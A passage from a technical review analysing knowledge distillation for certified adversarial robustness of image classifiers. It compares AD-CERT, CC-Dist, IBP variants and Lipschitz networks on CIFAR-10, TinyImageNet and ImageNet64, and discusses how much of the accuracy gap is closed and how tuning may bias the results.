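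AD-CERT's certified accuracy averaged 35.78% over three seeds, which suggests that the limit lies slightly above 35%. Melis and colleagues measured 35.05% for MTL-IBP, and De Palma's separate average is 35.06%, so this baseline does not look unusually weak in certified accuracy. The two studies used different verifiers, but this should matter little because so few images were undecided. AD-CERT's improvement of 0.7 points over MTL-IBP covers only a small part of the gap to SortNet.

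The bound weight α may explain the pattern better than either of De Palma's suggestions. His three benchmarks with clear gains all use an α of at most 0.01, while the one with weak gains uses at least 0.5. Mao, Müller and colleagues showed for linear networks that tight IBP bounds rule out many combinations of network weights. A student trained with a large α, which pushes it to keep its bounds tight, may therefore be unable to compute many of its teacher's features. This would also account for ImageNet64, where the student is far from its teacher but α is only 0.005.

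The existing results don't show whether the radius or the bound weight is responsible, because the two change together. Training CC-IBP and CC-Dist at 2/255 with α = 0.5 would separate their effects. If the teacher's benefit disappeared, the bound weight would be responsible, and if it survived, the larger radius would be. The experiment should take fairly little compute, since networks with tight bounds are quick to verify. De Palma estimates about 3 hours to verify a CC-Dist network at 8/255, compared with 30 hours at 2/255.

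### Distillation into pure IBP training

At α = 1, training uses only IBP bounds. Neither study reports distillation at this setting, and no one else seems to have published an attempt with an adversarially trained image classifier as the teacher. The formulas give different predictions.

In AD-CERT the teacher's weight is 1 − α, so at α = 1 the loss is plain IBP. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with several older losses for values of α between 0 and 1, and report that it had the highest certified accuracy and competitive standard accuracy, particularly as α increased. But close to α = 1, AD-CERT and MTL-IBP are nearly the same loss, so the teacher could hardly explain a difference there.

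In CC-Dist the teacher remains. At α = 1, CC-Dist, SABR-Dist and MTL-Dist all become the same loss:

L_ver + β R_ver

The second term could help certification directly. A small R\* keeps each margin close to the value that the student's last layer would give on the teacher's features, and a small R_ver does the same for the IBP lower bound:

z_low ≥ (the margin on the teacher's features) − ‖v‖ √R_ver

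As before, v holds the last-layer weights for the margin. IBP evaluates each feature at one end of its interval, and R_ver limits how far these ends can be from the teacher's features. For example, suppose v is (2, −1), there is no constant, and the teacher's features are 0.8 and 0.1, so the margin on the teacher's features is 1.5. If R_ver is 0.09, the IBP bound is at least 1.5 − 2.24 × 0.3, about 0.83, where 2.24 is the length of v and 0.3 is the square root of R_ver. Because the bound is positive, the student is certified on that margin without branch-and-bound.

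It is unclear whether training could make R_ver that small. Pure IBP training has the most accuracy to recover, with 67.49% standard accuracy at 2/255 in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, but it also restricts the student's features the most. If distillation is weaker at 8/255 because the bound weight is high, the gain should be even smaller at α = 1.

The closest precedent is in reinforcement learning, where Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play Atari games in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One network learns the value of each action in the usual way, and a student of the same design learns to choose the same actions and plays the game. Using two networks lets the first train without the robustness loss, because applying adversarial training directly to a network that learns action values severely harms its play.

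The student learns to choose the action that the first network ranks highest on the unperturbed frame. Its loss combines cross-entropy with an interval loss that trains it to choose this action throughout the box, and the interval loss gradually gets more weight during training. Fischer and colleagues report agents that are certifiably robust to changes of one intensity level per pixel, a radius of 1/255, with scores comparable to those of undefended agents.

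Here the teacher supplies the target, so it would keep its influence even if the interval loss had all the weight. The method is less useful for image classifiers, which already have correct labels, because a teacher's top choice differs from the correct label only when the teacher is wrong. To be useful at α = 1, AD-CERT would need to include the teacher's full probabilities in the IBP loss, with bounds on the margins between all pairs of classes. Nobody seems to have tested such a loss on image classifiers.

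## How much of the accuracy gap distillation closes

Distillation recovers only part of the standard accuracy that networks lose when they are trained for certification. CC-Dist closes about 43% of the gap to its own teachers on TinyImageNet, 21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 16% on ImageNet64 and 4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT closes little or none of the gap but adds some certified accuracy.

### Students beside their teachers

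De Palma compares the first CC-Dist network on each benchmark with its teacher, giving results in per cent. The certified figures cover only the first 500 evaluation images because branch-and-bound is very slow on adversarially trained networks.

| Benchmark | Standard, teacher | Standard, student | AA, teacher | AA, student | Certified, teacher | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
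| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23 | 81.55 | 73.26 | 70.71 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16 | 55.13 | 41.62 | 36.80 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18 | 43.78 | 34.17 | 32.30 | 17.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 40.30 | 28.17 | 25.34 | 17.87 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

Melis and colleagues make the same comparison for AD-CERT, with certified accuracy for the students on all evaluation images.

| Benchmark | Standard, teacher | Standard, student | AA, teacher | AA, student | Certified, student |
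|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 99.25 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 98.85 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 79.21 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 53.69 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 40.06 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

At the small radii, CC-Dist's students trail their teachers in standard accuracy by 6.68 points at 2/255 and 3.40 on TinyImageNet, while AD-CERT's trail by 9.46 and 6.72. At 8/255, AD-CERT's student is closer to its teacher (19.86 points behind, against 23.03), but only because that teacher is 4.61 points less accurate than CC-Dist's. On MNIST at 0.3, there is hardly a gap to close. The student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack, and so is that of MTL-IBP, which reaches 93.90% without a teacher.

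Melis and colleagues report that every teacher's certified accuracy is approximately zero, but they base this on ten images, which are too few to rule out a figure like 17.4%. De Palma's larger sample shows certified accuracy close to zero for three of his teachers, but not for the one on TinyImageNet. That teacher was trained without bounds, yet it has more than half the certified accuracy of its student on the same images.

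His samples of the first 500 images are also not typical of the full sets. The ImageNet64 student certifies 5.6% of its sample but 13.96% of the full set, and the TinyImageNet student certifies 32.6% of its sample but 27.88% of the full set. If the TinyImageNet teacher's figure fell in proportion to the student's, it would be about 15% on the full set.

### The share of the gap

To measure what the teacher adds, the student needs a baseline without one:

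share closed = (CC-Dist − CC-IBP) / (teacher − CC-IBP)

At 2/255, distillation closes 1.76 points of the 8.40-point gap in standard accuracy, or 21%. De Palma does not report the last two columns below, which are calculated from his figures. They use averages over six students but only one teacher per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Standard, CC-IBP | Standard, CC-Dist | Standard, teacher | Standard gap closed | AA gap closed |
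|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 | 81.59 | 88.23 | 21% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 | 55.18 | 78.16 | 4% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 | 43.86 | 47.18 | 43% | 55% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 | 28.62 | 40.30 | 16% | 19% |

The share of the standard-accuracy gap that distillation closes has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 2/255, 2 at 8/255, 5 on TinyImageNet and 9 on ImageNet64, counting only variation between students. The ImageNet64 figure is therefore very rough.

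The share of the gap closed also depends on which teacher the students are compared with. On TinyImageNet, the larger PreActResNet18 teacher reached 50.90%, and the same students close only 27% of the gap to it. The gap to an ordinary network, trained without regard to robustness, is also larger than the gap to the teacher. Mao and colleagues report 91.27% for an ordinary CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Against those figures, CC-Dist closes 15% of the gap on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3% at 8/255, and 38% on TinyImageNet.

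On TinyImageNet, the teacher's accuracy is within a point of the ordinary network's, so nearly all the loss comes from making the network verifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by about 13 points, and a student is unlikely to recover those points by imitating an adversarially trained teacher.

Adversarial training can also do better than a CNN-7 teacher. Brau and colleagues report a record of 74% for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which researchers usually measure at a radius of 8/255. CC-Dist's teacher has 41.62% at that radius. The record network was trained on 300 million generated images, so it is hardly a realistic target for a small certifiable network, but it shows how much of the problem these percentages leave out.

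Certified accuracy has no such obvious target, because the teachers' own certified accuracy is so low. A rough ceiling is the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack, which is the certified accuracy the student would reach if it were as robust as the teacher appears to be and the verifier never timed out. CC-Dist closes 9% of the gap between CC-IBP's average and that ceiling at 2/255, 2% at 8/255, 15% on TinyImageNet and 5% on ImageNet64. AD-CERT closes between 8% and 11% of the gap between MTL-IBP and the ceiling on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

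### What AD-CERT gains

On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 40.06%, below the 41.31% that De Palma's retuned CC-IBP averages without a teacher. AD-CERT appears to close 38% of the gap to its teacher when the baseline is the less accurate MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues.

The table compares AD-CERT with those CC-IBP averages on all three shared benchmarks, in percentage points. The figures for 8/255 use AD-CERT's three-seed averages, and the others come from single runs.

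| Benchmark | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −0.62 | +1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.37 | +0.89 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | −1.25 | +1.74 |

On this comparison, AD-CERT closes none of the standard-accuracy gap and certifies one or two more images in every hundred. Some of that certified lead over CC-IBP probably comes from a setup that favours certified accuracy, not from the teacher. The two groups used different code and verifiers, and their networks trained without teachers differ in the same way. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP has 35.97% standard and 27.73% certified accuracy in the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, but 41.20% and 26.37% in De Palma's runs.

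### Earlier advances of the same size

Gains of one or two points are normal in this field. De Palma's full list of recent advances includes SABR, CC-IBP, STAPS and Exp-IBP. STAPS combines TAPS and SABR, and Exp-IBP is a third mixed loss from the 2023 paper that introduced CC-IBP. Each table cell gives the gain in standard accuracy and then in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet64 |
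|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 1.05, 0.87 | 2.93, 2.59 | not listed |
| STAPS | 0.52, 0.14 | 0.13, 1.70 | not listed |
| CC-IBP (CIFAR-10) or Exp-IBP | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.33 | 2.40, 0.91 |
| CC-Dist | 1.76, 0.92 | 2.55, 1.16 | 2.21, 0.56 |

On ImageNet64, Exp-IBP's gains were slightly larger than CC-Dist's. CC-Dist's gains are averages over six runs, measured against a baseline in the same code, while the older gains are differences between single runs.

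SABR's history shows that reported gains can depend heavily on tuning. SABR originally beat plain IBP by 2.59 points of certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. When Mao and colleagues tuned both methods, the lead shrank to 1.14 points, and the older CROWN-IBP reached 22.14%, ahead of SABR's 20.96%. De Palma's own SABR baseline then reached 26.46% certified and 41.13% standard accuracy, compared with 20.46% and 28.85% in the original SABR paper. These increases of about six and twelve points came from better settings, and perhaps partly from a different verifier. Adding a teacher raised certified accuracy by a further 0.85 points and standard accuracy by 2.79.

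### Could tuning explain the gains?

The best argument for doubting both studies is that careful tuning without a teacher has sometimes improved accuracy several times more than the teacher did. Plain IBP is the simplest method in the field and had been around for years, yet Mao and colleagues raised its certified accuracy at 2/255 from 52.85% to 55.99%, with changes that included more careful batch normalisation and a search for the right ℓ1 penalty. That gain of 3.14 points is more than three times CC-Dist's certified gain on the same benchmark. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 0.47 points in the original papers to 0.13.

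On the two larger datasets, lowering α alone brought at least half of the improvement in standard accuracy over the best mixed losses of 2023. In single runs on ImageNet64, the smaller α added 0.39 points of certified accuracy and the teacher added 0.27. On TinyImageNet, the smaller α added 0.35 points and the teacher added 1.35, so the teacher clearly mattered more there.

Both groups also tuned on the evaluation images, and De Palma picked each teacher by how its student performed on them. Picking the best of several noisy results overstates its true accuracy. Suppose five teachers were equally good and certified accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, about what his CC-Dist networks show at 2/255. The best of the five students would then beat the average by about 0.27 points by chance. That is a quarter of CC-Dist's certified gain in the first run at that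 radius, and it would be more than half of AD-CERT's 0.46-point lead over MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet.

Repeating the runs removes most of this luck, and CC-Dist's average gains remain at the small radii. De Palma also tuned the baseline on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64, lowering CC-IBP's α until certified accuracy began to fall and keeping the smallest value before that point. A still smaller α would have raised CC-IBP's standard accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy, whereas CC-Dist improves both. On CIFAR-10, neither method had its α tuned for this study. Luck would also be unlikely to produce nearly the same gain with CC-IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R.

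Repetition cannot correct for settings that happen to suit the particular evaluation images. Choosing the teacher and all other settings on a few thousand held-out training images would be an easy way to avoid this problem. The bias is probably small, because De Palma compared few settings on 10,000 or more images, but it favours the method with more settings to choose.

The evidence for AD-CERT is weaker at the small radii, where Melis and colleagues did not repeat their runs. They started from the settings that Mao and colleagues had tuned for MTL-IBP and seem to have kept α unchanged on CIFAR-10, which would have favoured the baseline. But on TinyImageNet they changed three settings and compared the result with an MTL-IBP network without those changes.

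Melis and colleagues also defend their result with trade-off curves at one perturbation radius, which plot certified against standard accuracy for several methods as α varies. A comparison at single points can favour a method just because its rival's α was badly chosen. The curves make that an unlikely explanation for AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy at this radius, but they don't rule out the effect of other settings, such as the ℓ1 penalty. Melis and colleagues also call AD-CERT's standard accuracy only "competitive", which is a weaker result than beating the other methods on both measures.

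### Lipschitz networks and generated data

Distillation helps least at 8/255, where other methods have helped more. The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The ℓ∞-dist Net baseline and the results with generated images come from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023). ℓ∞-dist Net is an older relative of SortNet, and neither was trained with a teacher.

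| Network | Generated images | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | none | 54.13 | 34.89 |
| CC-Dist | none | 55.18 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | none | 53.76 | 35.78 |
| SortNet | none | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| SortNet | 10 million | 54.75 | 41.78 |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | none | 57.19 | 34.00 |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1 million | 62.02 | 37.53 |

Changing the architecture to SortNet raises certified accuracy by about five points without lowering standard accuracy. ℓ∞-dist Net trained with generated data exceeds both distilled students by about seven points in standard accuracy and two in certified accuracy. For certificates at 8/255, either of these networks is probably a better starting point than a distilled CNN-7.

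SortNet's advantage does not hold at the small radii. In De Palma's comparison with published results, SortNet trails CC-Dist by 14 points in standard accuracy and 8 points in certified accuracy at 2/255, and by 18 and 10 points on TinyImageNet.

Altstidl and colleagues used existing images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own training set, so the gain needs no outside data. In each epoch, 70% of the training images were generated and 30% were real. They found that the gain was larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy). For SortNet, the generated images replaced dropout, a form of regularisation that switches off random parts of the network during training. Removing dropout lowered SortNet's best certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% without generated images but raised it from 41.32% to 41.78% with them.

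Their experiments do not include networks trained with IBP bounds. Mao and colleagues set the ℓ1 penalty so that training and evaluation accuracy roughly match, which leaves little generalisation gap for extra images to close. Generated data might therefore help CNN-7 little unless the penalty were also reduced.

The gains from generated data and soft labels may also overlap. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which studies ℓ2 Lipschitz networks, attributes the benefit of generated images to their being easier to classify on average, although training on them alone made results worse. When easier images are added, hard images that the network could not classify robustly anyway have less influence on training. Soft labels have a similar effect, because a teacher with low confidence on a hard image gives the student a target with a smaller margin. If both methods work for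 this reason, their gains would not simply add up.

Adding more data also has limits. Brau and colleagues report that generated images raised the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks by up to 8 points, and they cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%. Altstidl and colleagues saw little difference between five and ten million generated images, so gains do not seem to continue at that rate.
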